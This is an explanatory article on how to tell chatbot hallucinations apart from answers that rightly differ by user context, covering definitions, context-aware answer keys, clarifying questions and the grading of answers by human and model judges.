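# Telling factual errors apart from answers that vary with the user in chatbot outputs

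## What a chatbot's answer depends on, and what counts as a hallucination

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini answers questions with text from a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of writing which words tend to follow which. Some of that text is false, and a plausible falsehood from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Chatbots also give different people different answers by design, because many questions have no single right answer for everyone. For example, the number to call in an emergency is 911 in Boston, 000 in Sydney and 112 in Paris. A tester who sees "911" on one screen and "000" on another cannot tell whether anything has gone wrong without knowing where each user was and what information the chatbot had received about their location.

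### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Write $y$ for the answer, $x$ for the question as worded, and $u$ for the user context, meaning everything the chatbot receives about the asker besides the question: location, language, stored memory, profile, earlier messages. The probability of a particular answer is then

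$$p(y \mid x, u) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, u)$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token.

The formula omits the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot's operator places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. This works as long as the prompt is the same for everybody, but operators often write user context into it. When a user of Duck.ai, the chatbot of the search company DuckDuckGo, turns on approximate location, the company adds the nearest city to the instructions it sends to the model provider. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over time, the system prompt instructed the model to fit its replies to a summary of the user's past conversations or to a survey, if it had either. OpenAI says in its help pages that ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. All such material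 belongs to $u$, wherever it appears in the input.

What counts as right depends on the same inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of valid responses and a set of errors separately for each prompt. Two of its prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of..." and the same words beginning with "He". The continuation "her mind" is valid for the first and an error for the second. A trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two, can't distinguish these prompts because both end in "out of". The paper proves that if the two prompts come up equally often, such a model must be wrong at least half the time. A chatbot that receives no location is in the same position with Boston and Sydney. It has the same distribution of answers for both users, so if it has to name a single number, it will be wrong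 for one of them however good the model is.

### Why two answers to one question differ

A chatbot's answers can vary for five reasons: chance, the wording of the question, the user context, the web pages the chatbot retrieved, and a change of model or date.

Tokens are drawn at random, so the same $x$ and $u$ can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Answers can also vary between repeats without any of them being false. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent ChatGPT pairs of identical requests of the "best plumber near me" kind, and the two lists of recommended businesses had only 23% of their names in common. When each request had a different city, the overlap fell to 4%. Looking only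 at the 4% would greatly overstate the city's effect.

A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of a question even when the meaning stays the same. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 language models on multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the options in a different order. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% regardless of the order, but its choice changed on some 60% of the questions, with the gains and losses cancelling out. The models are small and now several years old, so the 60% is a poor guide to current chatbots, but the result shows that a stable score can hide changing answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies only questions that a model answers correctly as first worded but gets wrong when they are paraphrased.

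The earlier messages in a conversation are the easiest part of the user's context to manipulate. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) took 180 real conversations and had a model answer the last message of each twice, once with the whole conversation before it and once with nothing. A second model judged whether the difference between the answers, ignoring style and detail, could change what the user does. It could in an estimated 44.7% of cases (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The judge scored the answer with full context higher in 36% of cases and lower in 6%. But the model answered only once per condition, so an unknown part of the 44.7% is chance variation between answers to the same input.

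Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and different pages can lead to different answers. The other causes can also affect an answer by changing what the search returns. Ganesh and colleagues found that paraphrases of one question could bring back different documents, and that this happened most for questions with unstable answers. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT has stored that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, so it turns a request for nearby restaurants into a search for good vegan restaurants in that city. Chen and Koudas found that results stay local even when the search queries name no place. For a question about when to plant tomatoes, with the user's location set to Boise, Idaho, ChatGPT cited Oregon State University's extension service. A tester who reads only the chatbot's queries would miss the effect of location.

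Finally, answers can change over time because a provider can replace the model behind a product, the web changes, and sometimes the truth does too (who is prime minister, say). Over short spans the change may be slight. Chen and Koudas repeated their Gemini questions from the same connection after three days and found that the cited sources differed barely more than between two immediate repeats. According to OpenAI, what ChatGPT retains from past chats can also change over time, so a volunteer's account may not send the model the same user context $u$ in April as it did in March.

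### Two senses of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in early work on machine translation, "hallucination" meant a translation unrelated to its source text. Researchers on automatic summarisation then applied the word to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. Hallucination in this sense is a failure to be faithful to a given text. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word shifted towards meaning fluent text that is factually wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it that way, for "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

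The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from the source-based sense of the term. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that can't be checked against it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, imagines an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the regulator rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination. A summary claiming that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic, because the article doesn't mention any such testing.

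Extrinsic material can be true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that is missing from the reference answer but may well be accurate. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) stresses that "extrinsic to the source" and "factually incorrect" are different things. A grader who confuses them will mark good answers as false.

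The same answer can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not in the other. Liu and colleagues suppose that a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone working on summarisation could call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state three things in advance: the reference world against which it judges claims, how much of that world the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They add that a fixed list of right answers is often too crude a reference world, because truth can depend on the situation. Their example is a software agent whose claim to see an object is true or false depending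 on which doors it has opened. The emergency number is a simpler example. If the answer key, the list of accepted answers used for grading, contains only "911", the number for the United States, then a correct answer in Sydney will be marked as a hallucination.

Surveys do not agree on one taxonomy of hallucination. A common scheme divides it into factuality and faithfulness types. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) follows this scheme, while *HAD* (2025) starts from a similar definition and arrives at 11 fine-grained categories. Definitions vary more than the labels do. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, which is much narrower than "cannot be checked against the source". *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) uses a broader definition of hallucination that includes factually correct statements if nothing in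 the training data supports them. People outside the company that trained the model could not easily apply this definition.

Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer must sound confident to count as a hallucination. The annotation rules of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in hallucination detection, class a hesitant wrong answer as an ordinary error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for the same distinction in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and show that researchers seldom make it. Of the 91 papers they reviewed from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published hallucination rate is therefore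 hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes.

### Consistency and correctness

When two people ask a chatbot the same question, the answers sometimes agree and sometimes differ, and in both cases they can be right or wrong.

| | Both answers right | Both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | Two people in Boston ask for the emergency number and both get 911. | Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, for a pregnant patient while Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options. |
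| **Different answers** | A person in Boston gets 911 and a person in Sydney gets 000. | DeepSeek-V3 produced three different birthdays for one man when Kalai and colleagues asked. |

Some pairs of answers don't fit in a single column. If users in Boston and Sydney are both told to call 911, the answers agree, but the one given in Sydney is dangerous. A grader therefore has to judge each answer by whether it is correct for the user who received it. A reply that asks which country the user is in counts as an abstention and is left out of the table.

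Ganesh and colleagues introduced the idea of treating consistency as a separate axis, but their version doesn't cover the Boston and Sydney pair. They used multiple-choice questions with one correct option each, so two different choices could never both be right, and they labeled every unstable answer "randomness", including those that happened to be correct. That label is reasonable if only the wording changes, but it would be a mistake to use it in a test where the askers' circumstances change too.

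Inconsistency is often described as a kind of hallucination. Cossio's survey, for instance, counts statements that contradict each other across separate interactions as "logical inconsistencies." Its formal definition of hallucination, taken from earlier work, assumes exactly one correct output for every input. If the input is only a typed question about which emergency number to call, either 911 or 000 must be a hallucination under that definition. Counting the user's context as part of the input solves this case. It doesn't solve the case of a request for a good novel, which has thousands of acceptable answers for the same reader on the same day.

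The claim is partly right. When a question has a single right answer that is the same for both askers, two incompatible answers cannot both be true, so at least one contains an error. The contradiction does not show which answer is false, and both may be, as with the birthdays. Contradictions within one answer are simpler, because a biography that gives a man's birth year as 1980 and later as 1975 contains a mistake no matter who reads it.

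Agreement among a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are true. Ganesh and colleagues tested four automatic hallucination detectors, all based on some measure of the model's uncertainty, on three sets of questions. The average detector score differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. Such detectors will tend to miss a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

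### The order of a test

Neither property can substitute for the other, so a test has to establish them separately. It does so in five steps, which must be done in order because each step supplies something the next one needs.

1. Classify the question. Decide, before looking at any output, whether the right answer depends on who is asking, and on which feature of the asker. For the emergency number, that feature is the country.
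2. Grade the answers against a key that holds the right answer for each context, using a criterion fixed beforehand (truth about the world, or support in a given text).
3. Repeat the identical request with nothing changed. The spread of the repeats is the noise baseline, and one way of putting a number on it is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers scatter over different meanings.
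4. Vary the context, one feature at a time, and see whether the answers now differ by more than the baseline.
5. Diagnose. Only at this point can a tester tell whether "911" and "000" are two right answers, a chance slip, or a context-induced error, in which the user context itself led the model to a false answer that it would not otherwise have given.

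## Deciding whether the right answer depends on who is asking

A grader can't call an answer wrong without knowing whether the question has one right answer, several, or a different one for each asker. Published tests often skip this decision, which makes their scores less reliable. Natural Questions, a widely used collection of real Google searches, contains the question "Who is the richest club in the championship?", and its answer key accepts only Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City and was marked wrong. But the Championship is English football's second division, where Leicester played in 2023–24 and Manchester City have not played since 2002, so Leicester City may well be the better answer.

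*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used a language model to find underspecified questions, whose intended meaning can't be determined from the wording alone. It flagged 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and 53% in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions. These shares are rough because the classifier matched expert labels on only 77% of a check set, so much of the 16% could be misclassified. Models then rewrote the flagged questions to fit the accepted answers, and GPT-4o's score on those from Natural Questions rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. Because the rewriting model saw the accepted answer, the original wording explains at most about 20 percentage points of the apparent error.

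### Five kinds of question

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, give a simple test of dependence. A question depends on a type of context, such as place, if there are two values of it, $c_i$ and $c_j$, whose right answers differ:

$$a_i \neq a_j$$

The right answer to "When was the last time states were created?" depends on who is asking, because it is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. Zhang and Choi compare answers only across places and dates, but the same test works equally well for personal circumstances such as age, pregnancy or employment. Two contexts with different right answers are enough to prove that the answer depends on the user. Ruling this out is harder and can take knowledge of the subject. A grader who doesn't know Kazakhstan's history, for example, can't tell whether the answer to a question about its capital has ever changed.

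Not every difference between right answers comes from a difference between askers, so a tester needs more than two groups.

| Kind of question | Test | Example | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fact | No change of asker, place or date changes the answer | Who composed the music for the first Harry Potter film? | The answer in the key |
| Fact that depends on context | Two askers' circumstances give different answers, and each answer is settled | What number do I call in an emergency? | The answer for this asker |
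| Question missing a detail | The words fit several things, and the asker's circumstances don't pick one out | Who played Annie? | An answer that names its reading, or a question back |
| Recommendation | Two people who agree on all the facts can still want different things | Which smartwatch is best? | Any option that meets the stated needs, accurately described |
| Contested question | Experts or authorities disagree, and no further detail would settle it | Which paintings belong to this art movement? | A fair account of the disagreement |

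Fewer facts are fixed than it seems. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes SimpleQA, a test set whose questions must each have a single, indisputable answer that will never change. One question asks who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, and it specifies "in Season 13" because a new season might change the answer. A tester can fix the answer to almost any factual question by adding such details, but the question then can't be used to test how a chatbot responds when the season or country is missing.

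A tester can't always tell from the wording alone whether a question depends on context or is missing a detail. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous questions by what is unclear: the time, the place, the identity of a person, the version of a work, the scope of the question or the meaning of a phrase. The user context given to a chatbot may well include the time and place. For example, *MasterChef Junior* started on different dates in the United States and Britain in 2018, and a chatbot that knows the user's country can give the right one. The context would rarely show whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version of *Annie*. The tester therefore has to classify the question together with the context the chatbot will receive.

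Recommendations still contain factual claims. Two different lists of smartwatches can both be good, but including a watch that doesn't exist is an error for every reader. A grader should judge the choice of products against the user's stated needs, and check claims about price, features and availability as ordinary facts.

Some questions look contested only because they don't name a source. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) rejects two topics as unverifiable: the best-selling novels of a decade, because rankings differ, and the famous paintings of an art movement, because experts disagree about what belongs. The question about novels has a fixed answer once it specifies a ranking. Specifying an expert helps much less with the paintings, because the question is then about that expert's opinion.

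People won't always agree on whether an answer depends on who is asking. Zhang and Choi had three annotators judge each question, and agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.62 for dates and 0.56 for places (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators disagreed, for example, about a question on when electric trains were introduced, which can refer to anywhere in the world or to the asker's country. Zhang and Choi counted a question as dependent if two of the three annotators said so, and discarded the 11% on which the votes split or most annotators answered "maybe". A tester with fewer questions could keep the disputed ones and report them separately.

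### Local rules and facts about a place

A question about a country can have the same answer for everyone. The capital of Ghana is Accra whether the user is in Accra or Oslo, but the speed limit in towns depends on where the user is driving. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, built a labelling procedure around this difference and applied it to more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams, in 91 languages and from 86 countries. GPT-5.5 did the labelling. It went through four categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first that fitted:

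1. Region-conditional: people in several countries could ask the same question and need different answers, because laws, institutions or official positions differ. Voting ages and prescription rules belong here.
2. Region-agnostic: the answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics or physics.
3. Region-anchored: the question concerns a particular place and has one fixed answer that international reference works record, such as a capital or a major war.
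4. Region-embedded: the answer is fixed too, but mostly local or specialist sources record it, as with folk customs and regional cooking.

Only region-conditional questions need a separate answer for each country. But the label describes a question template, so a tester can't rely on the label alone to decide whether the answer depends on who is asking. A question about the voting age in Kenya counts as region-conditional because the answer could differ for another country, but it has the same answer for every asker because it names Kenya. The tester also has to check whether the question names the place or leaves it to the user context.

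The commercial models and Gemma 4-31B, the best open-weight model in the comparison, all did worse on region-conditional questions than on region-anchored ones, by 7 to 15 percentage points. These are their accuracies in the questions' original languages:

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
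| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% |

Missing context cannot explain the lower scores, because the prompt included the country each question came from. Either the model didn't know the local rule or it applied another country's, and we can't tell which from the accuracies. The gap between the categories is also hard to interpret, since the exams differ in subject and difficulty. These models' accuracy dropped most from region-anchored to region-embedded questions, which suggests that thin documentation hurts accuracy more than dependence on the country does.

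Two human annotators gave the same label to 76 of 100 sampled questions, and GPT-5.5 matched their labels about 80% of the time. The more serious worry is that the region-conditional group includes historical interpretations, religious positions and disputed events. Romanou and colleagues warn that accepting only one option for a whole region can present one authority's view as fact. A tester can move such questions to the contested group, or reword them to ask what a named curriculum teaches, which is documented.

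### Building a context-aware answer key

A context-aware answer key lists the set of accepted answers, $A(q, c, t)$, for each combination of question $q$, context $c$ and date $t$. An answer $y$ is correct if it means the same as any member of that set. For a fixed fact, the set is the same for every context and date, so the question needs only one entry.

| Question | Context | Accepted answers | Valid |
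|---|---|---|---|
| What number do I call in an emergency? | Australia | 000; also 112 from a mobile phone | Check again each year |
| | France | 112; also 15, 17 or 18 for ambulance, police or fire | Check again each year |
| | No country received | The numbers for several countries, labelled; or a request for the country | Check again each year |
| Who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA? | Any | Ray Allen | February 2011 to December 2021 |
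| | Any | Stephen Curry | From December 2021; check again each season |
| What do people here eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival? | Bulgaria | Not applicable: a reply that the festival is not a local custom | Check again every few years |

An answer key may need more than one answer per country, as with emergency numbers. A strict key that lists only "000" for Australia would fail a chatbot for telling a user that 112 works from a mobile. Keys can also be too narrow for questions that have the same answer for every user. A TriviaQA question about who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride" has Mendelssohn as its only accepted answer. These are two different pieces, and Wagner wrote the second. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash was marked wrong for answering Wagner.

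Accepted answers to questions about customs have to come from people who live with those customs. *BLEnD* (2024), a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures, put each question to five annotators from the country concerned and recorded how many gave each answer. These counts show whether a country has one usual answer or several. They work better for questions about breakfast or school sports than for questions about law, where five people can share the same mistake. For legal questions, the tester should use the official text.

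Annotators for *BLEnD* could also mark a question as "not applicable" to their culture or answer "I don't know". An answer key should keep these apart, because "not applicable" is a finding about the country, while "I don't know" only means that the tester needs another annotator. If a chatbot confidently names a traditional dish in reply to a question that doesn't apply, it has made an error. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition that extended the collection to 33 datasets, kept both options and gives the Mid-Autumn Festival in Bulgaria as an example of a question that doesn't apply.

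Dates need as much care as places. Zhang and Choi asked their annotators for the current answer, the previous one and the dates of each change, and had another person check most of the timelines. Their data lists Reggie Miller as the leading three-point scorer in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014, answers that were right at the time but are wrong now.

Some changes to correct answers are easier to plan for than others. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) distinguish between scheduled changes, occasional ones such as a new attorney general, and less predictable ones such as which African economy is largest. They found an old answer key that gave "Beijing" as the host of the next Winter Olympics, and corrected it to Milan. The Milan games took place in February 2026, so the correction is now out of date too. When a change is scheduled, the tester can write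 an exact expiry date in the key. For other changes, the entry should include the date of the last check and a deadline for the next.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took questions whose answers can change over time from five popular test sets and searched for the current answers. As of July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the accepted answers were out of date, depending on the set. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of these questions. The exact shares are uncertain because the search was fallible (reviewers found that about 90% of its answers matched the evidence it had retrieved). But scoring against answer keys this outdated will count many correct, newer answers as hallucinations.

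### When a question is the best reply

A chatbot should ask for a detail if the right answer depends on it, the chatbot doesn't have it, and no short answer would cover the likely cases. For example, if a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child without stating the child's age or weight, the chatbot should ask, because a guess could do harm and a table of every dose would be easy to misread. If someone asks for an emergency number, a short list by country is better than a question, because the user may not have time for a second message. If someone asks when a television series starts, "in the United States, it starts on..." is enough, because a British reader can see that the date is for a different country.

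The answer key has to record, for each context, whether the chatbot should ask a clarifying question. Asking which country the user is in is correct when the user hasn't shared a location, but wastes their time when they have already named the country. Tests therefore need both kinds of case. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out tasks, pairs each case in which the agent should hold back with a variant in which it should act, so an agent cannot score well by asking every time. OpenAI (2025) gives similar advice in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. When acting for a user, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask where appropriate.

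Models have tended to ask for clarification too seldom. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt contained only the question, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". However, most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the phrase suggests. The models date from the time of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 or earlier, so the 5% is more useful as a historical low than as an estimate for current chatbots.

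Adding retrieved passages to the prompt made the models produce even fewer clarifying questions. This matters for chatbots that search the web, since a page that answers one interpretation of a question can make the question seem clear enough to answer.

### What happens when a detail is missing

Vague questions and wrong answers tend to go together. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analysed GPT-4o's answers to 369,837 questions and counted how many of six paraphrases of each question led to a wrong answer. Questions that lacked specificity had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a higher risk category, before adjusting for the test set they came from. This is a correlation, and vague questions may be harder in other ways too. They are also the questions for which grading against a fixed answer key is most likely to mark a right answer wrong.

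Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the first problem by comparing 142 factual questions with incomplete versions of the same questions. To make the incomplete versions, they deleted the referent, the person or thing the question is about. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models (Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4) answered each version once, at the setting that minimises randomness. This produced 710 replies to complete questions and 710 to incomplete ones.

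| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the key | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Did not match the key | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for the detail or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When the referent was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on a third of the questions, so the share of all replies that were wrong fell slightly. But the error rate among the questions they did answer rose. Harder questions among those they answered don't fully explain the rise, because it also appears when the same questions are compared. In 469 cases a model answered both versions of a question, and it was right only on the complete version in 97 of these and right only on the incomplete version in 20. The increase in the error rate ranged from 3 points for Nemotron 3 Super to 18 for Gemma 3.

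Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumed referent or mentioned that something was missing. This count comes from a search for set phrases, so it may have missed some unusual wordings. Hedges such as "I think" were of little use for telling incomplete questions from complete ones. They appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

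The weak point is the answer key, because Sadi and colleagues kept the original accepted answer after removing the information that made it the only right one. "Lakota" would be a correct answer about Sitting Bull, but it counts as an error here because the deleted name was Geronimo. So the 52.0% is the rate at which models missed the original meaning, and only an upper limit on the rate of false statements. "Lakota" would still be no use to a user who meant Geronimo. Matches with the key are equally hard to interpret, because some incomplete questions still pointed strongly to one answer, and in others the model may have guessed the most famous candidate and happened to be right.

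A context-aware answer key would grade most of these answers the same way. If a question is incomplete, answering it without naming a referent is a fault, whether or not the guess matches the deleted name. By that standard, 444 of the 710 replies (63%) were unflagged guesses. The true share is lower because some questions were still answerable without the name. Sadi and colleagues have published all the outputs, so anyone could check how many of the roughly 245 "wrong" answers are right on another reading of the question.

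The researchers also found a problem in their own scoring. Their two raters agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample, but both had been marking requests for clarification as incorrect answers. An audit moved 247 replies into the abstention category. The only others there were four empty replies, so the raters had not marked any written reply as an abstention. Without the audit, a third of the replies to incomplete questions would have counted mostly as hallucinations. The corrected category still counts both requests for the missing detail and plain refusals, so if the models ever refused outright, 33.7% slightly overstates how often they asked. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have lowered the figure.

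*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of longer answers, seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers tested deep research agents, programs that run many searches and write a report with citations. They removed details from the queries, such as the scope of the question, its technical terms and the user's preferences. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, removing all of these cut the score for covering what the user needed from 0.79 to 0.29 for the agent DR Tulu and from 0.61 to 0.22 for GPT-5.4 with search tools. But citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, hardly changed on the two test sets where the researchers could measure it. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, neither a statistically significant change. Wen and colleagues conclude that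 incomplete queries do not lead to more hallucination.

The two studies measure different things. Citation precision is a form of faithfulness, so it misses uncited falsehoods and errors in the documents. Sadi and colleagues measured agreement with an answer that could no longer be determined from the question. An agent can do well on citation precision and badly on agreement by writing an accurate report about the wrong subject. When Wen and colleagues removed the tonsillectomy from a question about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after that operation, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients who cough up blood. Its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 because the judge still graded it against the complete question.

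The agents rarely asked what the user meant. When all the details were removed, DR Tulu and the third agent, Tongyi-DR, asked in at most 2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18%, depending on the test set. These rates are below the 33.7% in Sadi and colleagues' test, probably in part because "this chief" is obviously incomplete, while a question about tranexamic acid and bleeding seems complete. A published rate of asking therefore depends as much on how visible the gaps were as on the model.

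When a question is incomplete, a grader should record whether the chatbot asked for the missing detail, whether it named the reading it chose, and whether its claims are true on that reading. DR Tulu's report would fail the first test. A heading such as "for patients coughing up blood" would have met the second and let the reader spot the mismatch before relying on the advice. The report might pass the third, but only checking its medical claims could establish that.

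## Grading answers for factual error

With an answer key, a grader splits each answer into claims, checks each one, and marks the answer correct, wrong or abstained. Checking is the hard part because chatbot answers usually include claims the key doesn't cover.

### From claims to a grade

Suppose a chatbot is asked who composed the music for the first Harry Potter film, and it replies, "John Williams, who also wrote the score for *Jaws*." If the answer key contains only "John Williams", the grader can check the claim about Harry Potter against the key but has to look up the one about *Jaws*.

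Other testers can grade answers for factual error using the procedure Valjakka and colleagues gave their human annotators. The annotator lists the details in the answer, such as names, dates, numbers and places, and compares each with the reference answer. If the reference doesn't settle a detail, the annotator looks it up on Wikipedia or another website. AI tools may help with the search, but an annotator can't base a label on them alone. One false detail makes the whole answer wrong, so "Paris, founded in 1887" is a wrong answer to a question about the capital of France.

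This rule makes long answers more likely to be graded wrong. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, 2% of its one-claim answers will be wrong, compared with about 18% ($1 - 0.98^{10}$) of its ten-claim answers. A chatbot that writes more when it has a user's profile could therefore seem less accurate with the profile, even if each claim is just as reliable. A tester who compares contexts should also report the share of claims that are false.

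Abstentions need a separate mark, because "I'm not sure" contains no false claim and a grader with only two marks would have to count it as correct.

### Two criteria for a wrong answer

Valjakka and colleagues formalise two criteria that people often confuse. Here $a$ is the answer, $R$ is the set of reference answers and $c$ is a single claim. The notation $R \models c$ means that $R$ supports $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that $R$ contradicts $c$. A value of 1 marks a hallucination.

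$$y_{\text{faith}}=1\iff R\not\models c\ \text{ for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}=1\iff \text{for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a,\ \text{ either } R\models\neg c \text{ or } c \text{ is checkable and false}$$

Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

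| Answer (key: "John Williams") | Faithfulness criterion | Factual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "John Williams." | Fine | Fine |
| "John Williams, who also wrote the score for *Jaws*." | Hallucination | Fine |
| "John Williams, who won an Oscar for it." | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Hans Zimmer." | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The two criteria give different grades only for the *Jaws* answer. The key supports the claim about Harry Potter but doesn't mention *Jaws*, so the faithfulness criterion gives 1. Williams did write the *Jaws* score, and nothing in the key contradicts that, so the factual criterion gives 0. The Oscar claim fails both criteria because the Harry Potter score was nominated but didn't win.

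The faithfulness criterion usually suits summaries, since readers expect a summary to stick to its source. But if it is applied to an ordinary question with a two-word answer key, a chatbot loses marks for adding any true information that is not in the key.

### How well people and automated judges apply the criteria

To measure how much the choice matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public collections (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA) and had three small open-weight models answer each one. One person labelled all 900 answers by the factual criterion and found hallucinations in 401. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%).

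Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators had assigned their labels at random, in the same proportions. In this study $p_e$ was about 0.50, so kappa was 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879). This means agreement was about four-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa was lowest, at 0.690, on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

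Seven language models then judged the same answers under two prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination by the faithfulness criterion and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The other used the factual criterion and warned that "absent from reference" is different from "contradicted by reference". The table shows each judge's error totals over all 900 answers, taking the first person's labels as correct. A false alarm is a good answer that the judge flagged, and a miss is a hallucination that it passed.

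| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false alarms | Misses | Error rate | Factual prompt: false alarms | Misses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 14.1% | 54 | 58 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 42.8% | 76 | 47 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 30.0% | 58 | 66 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 24.7% | 65 | 90 | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 26.9% | 51 | 136 | 20.8% |
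| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 36.2% | 95 | 122 | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 36.0% | 26 | 260 | 31.8% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 good answers. Most of these flags probably followed the prompt, which said to flag every unsupported claim. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer good answers with the same prompt, which suggests that it applied the instruction less strictly. A tester can't assume that a stronger judge will apply the intended criterion if the prompt doesn't state it.

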